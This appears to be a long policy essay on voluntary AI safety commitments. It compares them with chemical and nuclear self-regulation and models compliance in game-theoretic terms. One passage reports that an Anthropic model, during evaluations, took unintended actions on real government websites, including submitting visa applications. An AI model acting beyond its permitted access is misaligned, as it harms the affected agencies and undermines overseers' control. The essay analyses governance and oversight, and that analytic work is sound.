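The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index to try to judge whether companies are doing enough on safety. The Institute gathers public evidence and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades each company in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful AI, and the Institute averages their grades.

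In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI had the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got better than a D for "existential safety", the area that covers control of very powerful AI. OpenAI's C+ from the Institute's panel is compatible with its 83 percent, the top score in Wang and colleagues' table, because the 2023 promises required little. A company can keep most of them and still be poorly prepared for the worst dangers.

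The grades are easier to dispute than a count of published documents, because experts can read the same evidence and disagree about what good preparation would look like. The panel also has more information about companies that answer the questionnaire. Google DeepMind objected that an earlier edition didn't reflect all of the company's safety work. The Institute, which chooses the panel and the indicators, has called for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI, so a company that rejects that goal might expect a poor grade. The Index is a useful summary of what a group of worried experts think, but it can't show that a company broke a promise.

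### The first two months of the Accord

No signatory of the 2026 Accord has missed a deadline yet, because the first ones fall on 31 December. When the companies met the administration's task force on 3 December, with SpaceX attending as the owner of xAI, their commitments were still plans. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, describes what the companies will do by the end of the year and in January, but doesn't name an auditor or a board committee at any of them. The board committees are supposed to review compliance with the Accord, so each company's own directors will be the first to judge whether it has complied.

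OpenAI has announced something close to the outside check that the Accord describes. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, introduces a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce examine OpenAI's safeguards, its monitoring systems and the alignment of its models. The assessors work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. The programme has rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, and an auditor would need such rules too.

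Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that outside researchers would get "employee level" access, but OpenAI's pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Some limits are reasonable, since an assessor who could copy model weights would be a security risk. But assessors can only find problems in the systems they can see, so the difference between the promise and the pilot matters.

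An embedded assessor also isn't necessarily an auditor. The Accord's auditor has to assess a company's controls as a whole, while a research group could do excellent work on one monitoring system without assessing the rest. OpenAI could meet the December deadline by giving one of the four that wider job or by hiring someone else.

The Accord's promise about results, that models won't access technical systems in unintended ways, was called into question sooner. On 9 October, ten days after the signing, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. A State Department spokesman said that in one incident, a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

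Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. At least one of the cases dated from July, before the Accord existed, so the disclosure doesn't by itself show that Anthropic broke its promise. It does show how demanding the promise is, since a similar incident today would be a breach even if every control had been in place and an auditor had approved them all.

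### What has a broken promise cost?

Rost uses a three-part test of accountability. Outsiders must be able to see what an organisation did, a competent body must be able to make it explain itself, and that body must be able to impose consequences. The joint promises have sometimes met the first requirement, occasionally come close to meeting the second, and almost never met the third.

The US government set up no way to monitor the 2023 commitments, so a company with a low score was accountable to no one. The commitments have outlasted the administration that obtained them, but still no inspector checks compliance. METR lists the Seoul signatories that never published a framework as companies that have "not yet published", which is a very mild penalty.

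Public criticism may have had slightly more effect. Google and xAI both published the missing model cards after outsiders complained, though they might have done so anyway, and publishing a document late takes little effort. Criticism seems to work best at getting companies to publish documents. There's less reason to think it makes them delay a release or spend more on testing.

Companies have rarely challenged one another over their joint promises. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI over Grok 4, but they spoke as individuals. None of the joint texts gives a signatory a formal way to complain about another. Companies also have a reason not to criticise rivals, since doing so might draw scrutiny to their own records.

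Customers haven't visibly punished these lapses either. Within a week of releasing Grok 4 without a safety report, xAI announced a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. The department had presumably been negotiating for some time, and it may have seen test results that the public hadn't. Even so, the department, one of the world's largest buyers of technology, didn't require xAI to publish a safety report first.

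The US government reacted more strongly to the visa applications, which had reached one of its own departments. According to Gold, the incident prompted the task force's first "action". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force told AI developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The instruction applied to developers generally, so Anthropic's rivals took on the same new duty. The most serious consequence for Anthropic alone was probably the loss of internet access in its evaluations, a restriction it had imposed on itself.

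## Do joint agreements sink to the level of the least willing member?

A company that dislikes a proposed safety rule can refuse to sign, so whoever drafts a joint commitment has a reason to ask for no more than the least willing company will accept. It is easy to conclude that joint agreements achieve nothing, or even that they make careful companies less careful. But the effect could also run the other way, with the careful companies pulling the others up. The evidence needed is different for each claim:

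| Claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The text asks only for what the least willing signatory already does | Every member met every duty before signing | At least one duty forces a member to change |
| Laggards rise to a new floor | The weakest members improve after signing, and similar outsiders don't | They stay where they were, or outsiders improve just as much |
| Leaders relax towards the group | The strongest members weaken their rules until they match the joint text or their peers | They keep or tighten their rules, or loosen them for unrelated reasons |

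An agreement could both raise the floor, meaning the lowest level of safety practice among the members, and give the safest companies an excuse to relax. All the members would then end up somewhere between the two original levels.

### Why the floor matters

In *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island where each landowner builds one stretch of the sea wall. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so raising any other stretch does not help. Some misuse of AI works similarly. If five companies' models refuse to help with a cyberattack and a sixth, equally capable model agrees, a criminal will use the sixth.

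Accidents are a little different, because every lab adds some risk. Suppose three labs have independent yearly accident chances of 1, 1 and 10 percent. The chance that none has an accident is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 88.2 percent, so the chance of at least one accident is 11.8 percent. If the two best labs cut their risk tenfold, to 0.1 percent each, the total falls only to 10.2 percent. If the worst lab halves its risk instead, the total falls to 6.9 percent. The two best labs can remove only about two percentage points between them, because the worst lab accounts for most of the total.

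This reasoning fails when one lab's model is far more dangerous than the rest. Suppose an accident at one of the careful labs would do 100 times as much damage as an accident at either of the others. If an ordinary accident does 1 unit of damage, the expected yearly damage is 1 unit from the lab with the dangerous model, 0.01 from the other careful lab and 0.1 from the careless one. Halving the risk at the lab with the dangerous model prevents ten times as much damage as halving it at the careless lab.

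The least willing member's effort also matters less for discoveries. Hirshleifer used the term "best-shot" for cases where a group benefits from its single best effort. If one lab finds and publishes a reliable way to detect deception in models, the others can use it even if their own research failed.

### What changed after Seoul

By September 2024, only four companies had published safety frameworks, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). One of them, Magic, hadn't yet signed the Seoul commitments. The commitments therefore required a document that thirteen of the sixteen original signatories didn't have, which counts against the claim that joint agreements sink to the level of the least willing member. The claim is closer to the truth for the content of those documents, because each company could set its own thresholds.

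Seven of the thirteen had published a framework by December 2025, which is fairly good evidence that laggards improved. To credit Seoul with the improvement, one would want to know what similar companies did without signing. Alibaba and DeepSeek neither signed nor published a framework, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one either, so something about China's market or regulation could explain all five cases.

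Stelling and colleagues, working at the research organisation SaferAI, also graded how demanding the twelve published policies were, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy scored 0 percent on a criterion it didn't mention and 100 percent on one it met to the highest standard. Phrases like "we may consider" scored lower than firm promises.

| When the company wrote its first policy or signed | Overall scores | Average |
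|---|---|---|
| Policy before Seoul | Anthropic 34%, OpenAI 33%, Google DeepMind 20% | 29% |
| Policy after signing at Seoul | G42 24%, Meta 21%, Amazon 18%, Microsoft 18%, xAI 16%, Naver 10%, Cohere 8% | 16% |
| Signed in 2025 | Nvidia 16%, Magic 11% | 14% |

The later policies are much weaker on average, though they have some substance. Eight of the twenty signatories still had no policy, so the Seoul commitments raised standards in the middle of the group but not at the bottom.

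A few of the later policies are stronger than the leaders' on particular points. Amazon scored 74 percent for its measures against theft and leaks, compared with 40 percent for Anthropic and OpenAI. G42 promised yearly external audits. Companies outside the five leading developers had the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI helped write G42's policy, so there is reason for some caution about G42's third place. A company with less capable models may also find it easier to publish ambitious promises, because it doesn't expect to have to keep them soon.

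The evidence on whether the leaders relaxed is mixed. Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of Google DeepMind's policy and found that the newer one was vaguer. The older version illustrated its threshold for automated AI research with progress at twice the 2020–2024 rate, while the newer one refers only to "historical rates". Google also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". But policies were also getting broader. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added sections in 2025 on dangers such as harmful manipulation and misalignment.

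xAI's policy weakened too. Its draft of February 2025 promised that outside red teams would test its safeguards. In the final version, that August, xAI said only that it "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. It also removed thresholds from the draft that Grok 4, released a month earlier, had exceeded on cyber tests. With a score of 16 percent, though, xAI is hardly an example of a leader relaxing towards the group. It is a laggard that made some progress and then gave part of it up.

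Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy is more informative. The Seoul agreement's duty to stop applies regardless of what a company's rivals do, but Anthropic's promises to delay now depend largely on its competitors. If Anthropic had weakened its policy only to match the agreement's terms, the policy would be no weaker than the agreement, but on a strict reading it is. Anthropic's stated reasons for the change would also have existed without the agreement. The leading companies did loosen some important rules, but there is little sign that the agreement caused this.

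### Other reasons why the policies look alike

The twelve policies share an outline. METR found that all of them covered safeguards for deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updates, and eleven covered the security of model weights. They differ more in the details. Anthropic, for example, scheduled its tests by both elapsed time and growth in computing power, while seven of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less for how clearly they committed to a schedule. Some policies list deleting a model's weights as a possible response to danger, while others list only pausing development.

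The Seoul commitments could have produced this shared outline, since they list what a framework should contain, but there are other possible explanations. The companies may have copied one another. They also had some of the same advisers, which would explain similar headings even at companies that barely compete. METR publishes example drafts and offers to help developers that are considering a policy, and the Frontier Model Forum published a list of components in November 2024, three months before the Seoul deadline.

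Several companies published their policies in February 2025. The Seoul deadline is a better explanation for this timing than approaching laws that require frameworks, because neither California's Senate Bill 53 nor the European Union's code of practice was final then. The laws probably had more influence on later revisions.

That influence may not always have made policies stricter. Under the California law, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer "may" to "will". xAI made that change in wording a few weeks before the bill became law. The timing doesn't show why xAI did so, but a company can weaken the wording of its policy because its promises have started to carry legal consequences.

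### What the 2026 Accord asked of its weakest members

The Accord is a good test of the first claim because Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was a likely candidate for the least willing member, wrote the first draft. He had distanced Meta from calls to slow AI development (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Read the deal*). He came up with the idea for the Accord and circulated a draft before the White House lunch (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). The Accord's origins were first reported the day after the signing (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*). Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support among the guests and, with administration officials, reportedly helped shape the text.

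If the text required only what the least willing signatory already did, all four of its layers should appear in the weakest of the six companies' earlier policies. The table compares the layers with the policies that METR and Stelling et al. examined. The percentages are Stelling et al.'s scores for the nearest equivalent to each layer.

| Layer of the Accord | Strongest earlier commitments | Weakest earlier commitments |
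|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | All six policies covered cyber, chemical and biological risks | Meta's list of risks didn't include misalignment |
| Internal checking team | Anthropic 25% | Google DeepMind and xAI 10%; Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI 0% |
| External auditor or evaluator | Anthropic 75%, OpenAI 50% | Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI 10% |
| Independent board committee | OpenAI 90%, Anthropic 25% | Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI 10% or less |

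Three of the four layers went well beyond what the weakest members had published, and Meta was among the weakest on all three. Zuckerberg's draft therefore seems to have required more of Meta than Meta's own policy did. This comparison may overstate how much the Accord changed inside each company, because a company can have an audit team that its safety policy never mentions, and the six had reportedly adopted several of the Accord's practices before they signed. The policies compared also date from 2025, and some companies had revised theirs by the time of the signing.

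The first claim holds up much better on whether to slow down, the question that most divided the signatories. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called for a slowdown, and Zuckerberg had not. The Accord doesn't require anyone to slow down or stop, which is what the least willing member wanted. Meta may not have been the only obstacle. On the day of the signing, President Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of the technology, and he would have been unlikely to host the signing of a pact that did.

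This suggests a narrower claim, that the least willing member has the most influence over duties that could make it fall behind its competitors. Companies will accept duties they don't yet meet if the cost is modest, as it is for hiring an auditor.

### More members or stricter terms?

Stelling and colleagues' scores give a rough idea of how much the choice of terms matters. A joint agreement that matched only the lowest score in each of their four areas would score about 6 percent. One that combined the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median policy's score. The second agreement would require no new provisions, but many companies might refuse to sign it. Meta, for instance, refused to sign the European Union's code of practice in 2025.

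*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, by the economist Scott Barrett (1994), studies this problem for treaties that no higher authority can enforce. Such a treaty is stable only if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. A simplified version of the argument applies to companies. Suppose six developers can each adopt a strict safeguard that costs the adopter 10 and gives each of the six, including the adopter, a benefit of 4. With n adopters, each adopter gains 4n − 10 and each outsider gains 4n.

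Two adopters would lose 2 each, so two companies wouldn't adopt on their own. Three adopters would gain 2 each. None of the three wants to leave, because the other two would then give up as well and everyone would get nothing. But no outsider wants to join, because it gets 12 by staying out and would get only 6 as a fourth member. The agreement therefore stops at three members, although each of the six companies would gain 14 if they all took part.

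A milder safeguard might cost each adopter 1 and give every company a benefit of 0.18 per adopter. Five adopters would lose 0.1 each, and six would gain 0.08 each. All six join because the agreement collapses if any of them leaves, but they gain almost nothing. Membership equals the ratio of cost to benefit, rounded up to a whole company. The ratio is 2.5 in the first case, which gives 3 members, and about 5.6 in the second, which gives 6. Barrett concluded that treaties of this kind attract many members mainly when cooperation achieves little. In *Consensus Treaties* (2002), he added that countries can sometimes do better by asking less of each member and including everyone.

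Incentives are different for weakest-link risks such as smallpox, which Barrett discusses in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). As long as the disease survived in one country, it could spread to any other, so no country could enjoy the benefits of eradication until every country had eliminated it. Similarly, a safeguard against misuse achieves little until every developer of a comparable model has one. However, a country that failed to control smallpox suffered from the disease itself, while most of the harm from a misused model falls on people outside the company that built it. A developer therefore has less reason to join an agreement than a country did.

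Of the two main agreements, Seoul includes a duty to stop and attracted twenty signatories, while the Accord has no such duty and attracted six. These numbers seem to contradict the idea that strict terms keep companies out. One explanation is that membership depended partly on whom the hosts invited. Another is that Seoul's terms were less demanding than they looked, because each company chose its own thresholds and nobody could penalise it for ignoring them. A strict text can attract many members if they don't expect to have to follow it, but Barrett's model is about agreements that members follow.

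Negotiators could soften the trade-off by setting different terms for different companies, as Wang and colleagues recommend for future voluntary commitments. A joint agreement could place its strictest duties on the few developers with the most capable models and lighter ones on the rest. This would also suit the case in which one lab's accidents would do far more damage than the others'. But the companies with the strictest duties would also have the most to lose from a delay.

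### Companies that stay outside

Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the chief executives agreed the Accord, but neither company signed it, and apparently nobody has joined since. It isn't clear why Microsoft and Amazon stayed out after signing earlier agreements in 2023 and 2024.

They don't look less willing than the signatories on paper. Each scored 18 percent overall, slightly above Nvidia and xAI. Microsoft had the highest internal audit score of the twelve companies, at 50 percent, and the six signatories' policies were weakest on internal checking. Membership in the Accord is therefore a poor guide to which companies take safety seriously.

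Microsoft and Amazon have not made the Accord's promises about auditors and board committees, or promised to take part in the meetings on standards. If those meetings produce a standard that is expensive to meet, the two companies could ignore it and compete for the signatories' customers. The signatories would then have a reason to keep the standard cheap to meet, even if all six were willing to go further.

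Chinese developers of open-weight models pose a different problem. Anyone can download such a model, run it privately and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. The best of these models are some months behind the leading American models. If the Accord's signatories put strong protections on a model that can plan serious cyberattacks, and a downloadable model reaches the same level six months later, the protections would only have delayed criminals' access to that ability by six months. That delay could be very useful if software companies used it to fix their products.

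Developers a few months behind the leaders matter less for accidents with the most powerful new models, at least until they catch up. An agreement among the leaders can therefore do more to reduce those accidents than to reduce misuse of abilities that the leaders' models had last year.

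## What happened when other industries tried to police themselves?

Rival companies in other industries wrote joint safety rules long before AI developers did, often because an accident at one company had damaged them all. The American chemical and nuclear industries provide the best evidence on whether such rules work. Each set up a programme after a famous disaster and had to report enough data for outsiders to study the results.

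### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American public blamed the whole industry. In polls, most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, and the share with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

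The programme's six codes listed over 100 management practices on matters such as pollution, worker safety and emergency planning. Members had to keep reducing waste, but each company chose its own targets, much as developers chose their own thresholds after Seoul. Companies also assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check the results. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for breaking the codes.

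*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme's members cut pollution faster than non-members. It used the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Of those companies, 130 belonged to the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity so that a pound of war gas would not count the same as a pound of food colouring. They divided the pounds of each chemical released by the smallest spill of that chemical that a company must report. One pound of a chemical with a one-pound reporting threshold counts as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, which has a 5,000-pound threshold. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release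 in that year. A facility that released more than predicted counted as dirty, and a company counted as improving if its average gap from the prediction shrank.

The companies that joined were larger, better known and more focused on chemicals than the rest. They were also dirtier than others in the same branch. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members in the main comparison. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a test that depends on the few companies that joined late or left early. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to speed up members' improvement than that it slowed it.

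The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the period, so the programme would have looked successful to anyone who studied only its members. Progress sped up after 1990, but mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to the companies outside it, while membership gave poor performers a "smoke screen".

### Who joined, and what outside certification added

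Companies choose whether to join, which complicates any comparison between members and non-members. If companies joined because they found pollution hard to cut, the programme may not have caused their slow progress. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in a draft of *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to correct for this, partly by looking at each company's other plants. For example, a company might join because of political pressure in New Jersey, which would also bring its Louisiana plant into the programme for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. Even with this correction, members' plants didn't reduce their pollution relative to their size any faster than similar plants outside the programme. In some versions of the analysis, membership raised toxic air pollution by 7 to 9 percent.

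The results for accidents are more encouraging. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership cut accidents by 69 percent. That figure needs some caution, because members' plants had more accidents than other plants, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12. The reduction comes from a statistical model, which estimates that the same plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 without the programme and 1.32 with it. The result was significant only at the 10 percent level, according to the researchers' slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* A simpler method, matching similar plants, gives a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants instead of 2.99.

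Finger and Gamper-Rabindran have a plausible explanation for why the programme might reduce accidents but not pollution. Preventing an explosion saves a company legal and insurance costs, and closer attention from managers can be enough to do it. Cutting toxic releases often requires expensive equipment and may bring in no money, especially when the law doesn't limit the chemical. A joint AI programme might similarly do more to reduce failures that hurt a developer's own customers than misuse that harms strangers.

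King wrote in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report had credited the research with helping Responsible Care improve. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry had replaced the old codes with what it called "a modernized management system". From 2005, every member also had to be certified by an outside body.

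Third-party certification made no measurable difference in two studies. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. These results don't rule out a small benefit. They may be due to the fact that a certifier can confirm that a company has a management system without setting any limit on what its plants release. The 2026 Accord has a similar weakness, because its auditors check whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

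### Peer inspection of nuclear plants

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The presidential commission that investigated the accident told the industry to set and police its own standards, in addition to following stricter government rules. That December, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Within about a year, every American utility operating or building a nuclear plant had joined.

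A later commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, describes how the institute worked at the time:

1. **Inspection.** A team of about 20 people visited each site every two years. About a third were permanent staff, a third were on long loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks at the plant and several more on preparation and review.
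2. **Grading.** Each site received a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant problems serious enough for a shutdown.
3. **Peer pressure.** Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot.
4. **Insurance.** The industry's mutual insurer could see the grades and charged better plants less. A utility that left INPO would have risked losing its cover.
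5. **Referral.** INPO told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, if it found serious problems at a plant.

The public never saw the grades. Secrecy probably made managers more willing to talk openly to inspectors, but it also left outsiders unable to judge whether the inspectors were too lenient. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised some inspections as not rigorous enough and asked whether a body funded by the industry can be impartial.

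INPO put strong pressure on Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where inspectors began reporting serious safety problems in 1984. Some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and increasingly critical letters, and its concerns prompted the NRC to shut the plant. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan for restarting it, and several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

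The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote the main study of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title describes the utilities' position after Three Mile Island, when a serious accident at any plant could have ruined them all. Rees considered INPO highly successful, but called the NRC its "regulatory gorilla in the closet". An executive could ignore a bad grade from other utilities, but not an NRC order to close a plant.

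### Did INPO make reactors safer?

Severe nuclear accidents are too rare to be a useful measure of safety, so researchers look at unplanned shutdowns, which usually begin with a malfunction and put stress on the equipment. *Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) examined 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants. The average plant ran for 26 days between shutdowns of any kind in 1976–1979 and 53 days in 1986–1991. After the researchers adjusted for differences such as the time since refuelling, the risk of an unplanned shutdown had still fallen substantially.

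Most of the improvement came after 1985, at plants that had started with high risks. Most other plants showed no significant change. This pattern is consistent with peer pressure improving the weakest plants, although plants with unusually bad records tend to improve somewhat by chance. The timing also fits INPO's history. Some members challenged the institute during its first five years, and it then gained more authority, according to slides published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

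But the NRC had also increased its inspections and training requirements after the accident, and in the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years. David and colleagues credit efforts led by the NRC and don't measure INPO's contribution separately. Since every utility joined INPO, there are no American non-members to compare them with. The evidence is therefore fairly good for the whole system but much weaker for peer inspection alone.

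### DNA orders and terrorist videos

Two more recent programmes are closer to AI because they try to stop customers from misusing a product. Some companies make DNA to order, which a malicious buyer could use to build a virus. In 2009, five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members agreed to check customers' identities and compare each gene order with a shared database of sequences from dangerous organisms. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80 percent of the world's gene-synthesis capacity, so a customer they refuse can still try companies outside the consortium.

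Membership doesn't guarantee good screening either. In 2023, Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of MIT ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped them. A determined buyer could therefore get past the screening, but the test didn't measure how many less skilled buyers screening had deterred.

Cooperation has worked better for fixing a known weakness. Microsoft researchers found that AI tools could redesign toxins so that screening software missed them. They worked privately with the software's developers on a fix before publishing their findings in 2025. The updated software caught about 97 percent of the redesigned sequences most likely to work as toxins. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement to share vulnerabilities could produce similar benefits.

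In 2016, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube announced a shared database of "hashes", digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. The hashes let one company recognise a file another has found without receiving the file itself. Each company still decides what to remove. The four companies founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism the following year. Telegram did not join during the years when the Islamic State relied on it heavily.

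After a gunman livestreamed the mosque attacks in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook used a shared database to give other companies digital fingerprints of more than 800 altered versions of the video. It also reported removing 1.5 million copies from its own service within a day. These numbers show that companies can share fingerprints quickly, but they don't measure how many people avoided seeing the video as a result. Outsiders can't freely inspect the database, so they can't easily measure its effect or find its mistakes.

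### Five conditions for success

The chemical and nuclear programmes both began with shared blame but differed in most of the other conditions that seem to matter. The table compares both programmes with frontier AI in early December 2026.

| Condition | Responsible Care | INPO | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared blame for one member's accident | Strong after Bhopal | Strong after Three Mile Island | Partial |
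| Inspection | Self-assessment, with outside certification from 2005 | Peers at every site, every two years | Auditors due by 31 December, hired by each company |
| Real penalties | Expulsion, never used in the programme's first decade | Pressure from peers, insurance costs, referral to the NRC | None in the Accord |
| Few members | 130 to 160, out of about 1,500 companies | Every nuclear utility, 26 by 2010 | Six signatories, with several strong developers outside |
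| Credible regulator | Existed, but didn't enforce the codes | Could close a plant | California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework |

One company's mistake can already create work for its rivals, as the visa applications from an Anthropic model did. Trout expects an "AI Three Mile Island" to damage the whole industry's reputation. But a customer who loses confidence in one AI developer can switch to another, so a smaller accident may help competitors. Shared blame also gives companies a reason to improve the industry's image without improving its safety. King and Lenox think this was part of the problem with Responsible Care, since public opinion threatened the companies and the pollution itself did not.

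INPO chose its own inspection teams and staffed them with people who knew how to run a reactor. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and no shared body compares the results. A closer equivalent to INPO would use the same inspectors and the same grading scale at all six companies. Borrowing inspectors from rivals would be harder, because an engineer from one AI company could learn valuable secrets at another.

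INPO, the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, had little formal power, but an executive could lose money, standing or a job over a bad grade. AI developers could fairly easily copy its private meeting of chief executives, but the meeting would achieve little without grades that everyone accepted. Trout proposes a mutual insurer for frontier AI, which could add a financial penalty.

**Having few members** is the condition frontier AI comes closest to meeting. Six chief executives can meet in one room and notice if one of them makes excuses. But a small group can also agree to do less, as the US government accused car makers of doing with emissions technology in 1969. Unlike INPO's members, the Accord's signatories also don't include the whole industry.

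INPO may be losing that advantage. Camacho (2026) reported in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that several reactor start-ups were reluctant to join. Only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors belonged to INPO's scheme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others said that adapting INPO's model to smaller reactors raised questions, and that it was too early to commit fully before knowing more about how the NRC would oversee them. New AI developers could similarly question whether rules written by the current leaders suit them.

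A credible regulator is probably the most important missing condition, because inspection and peer pressure work better when a company can't ignore them. California's fines are small for a frontier developer, while the NRC can stop a plant from earning anything. A successful programme can also give people an argument for weaker regulation. Camacho found that the NRC's chair was defending plans for fewer inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture.

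### Why frontier AI is a harder case

Nuclear operators mostly didn't compete with one another when they founded INPO. Each utility sold electricity in its own area at prices set by regulators, who generally let it recover its costs. It wouldn't lose customers by teaching another utility how to avoid a shutdown, and it could pay for safety without worrying that a cheaper rival would replace it. Frontier AI developers, by contrast, sell similar products to many of the same customers.

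There is some evidence that competition alone doesn't make nuclear plants less safe. About half of American reactors passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets, mostly around 2000. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared them with the reactors that stayed under price regulation and found that safety improved after the transfers. A reanalysis, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. So the improvement is doubtful, but neither analysis suggests that competition made safety worse.

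The financial incentive for safety at nuclear plants may not carry over to AI. A reactor earns money only while running, and an INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million, so preventing malfunctions also protects profits. Hausman adds that this incentive depends on a regulator able to close unsafe plants. Extra testing of an AI model, by contrast, usually delays its sales.

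AI also changes much faster than nuclear power. INPO's inspectors could compare plants with a few known designs, and a visit every two years was frequent enough to be useful. Frontier developers can replace a leading model within months, as OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, so an inspector on INPO's schedule could miss whole generations of models.

Frontier AI also lacks a good equivalent of the records that made these studies possible. Chemical plants must report their releases every year, and reactors must report their shutdowns, whether or not the operator has joined a voluntary programme. King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be "almost impossible" in many industries. Without comparable records from AI developers inside and outside an agreement, it would be hard to tell a successful agreement from one that companies joined mainly for appearances.

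## Can rivals check that everyone is complying?

A developer that slows down while a rival secretly races could lose its place at the frontier. It therefore has reason to ask for proof before agreeing to slow down, and the proof has to arrive while the developer can still respond.

### How soon must cheating come to light?

In the one-round game between two developers, racing was the better choice whatever the rival did. But companies face much the same choice every few months, so a company that catches its rival cheating can race from then on. That threat can keep both companies complying if they care enough about the future.

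Suppose a company earns R each quarter when both restrain, P when both race, and T when it cheats on a rival that restrains. Let d be the weight it gives next quarter relative to this one. If the rival takes k quarters to notice, the cheat earns T for k quarters and P ever after. The first k quarters carry a share 1 − d^k of the total weight, so honesty pays at least as well as cheating when R ≥ (1 − d^k) × T + d^k × P. Rearranged, the condition is:

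d^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With T = 4, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 1/3. If d is 0.9, then d^10 is 0.35 and d^11 is 0.31, so detection can take up to 10 quarters. If the payoff from cheating, T, is 8 instead of 4, the right-hand side rises to 0.71, and the rival has to detect the cheating within 3 quarters. The table gives the longest delay, in quarters, for other values of d.

| Payoff from cheating | d = 0.8 | d = 0.9 | d = 0.95 |
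|---|---|---|---|
| T = 4 | 4 | 10 | 21 |
| T = 8 | 1 | 3 | 6 |

A company that is short of money has a low d. So does one that expects somebody to win the race soon, since it has fewer future quarters to protect.

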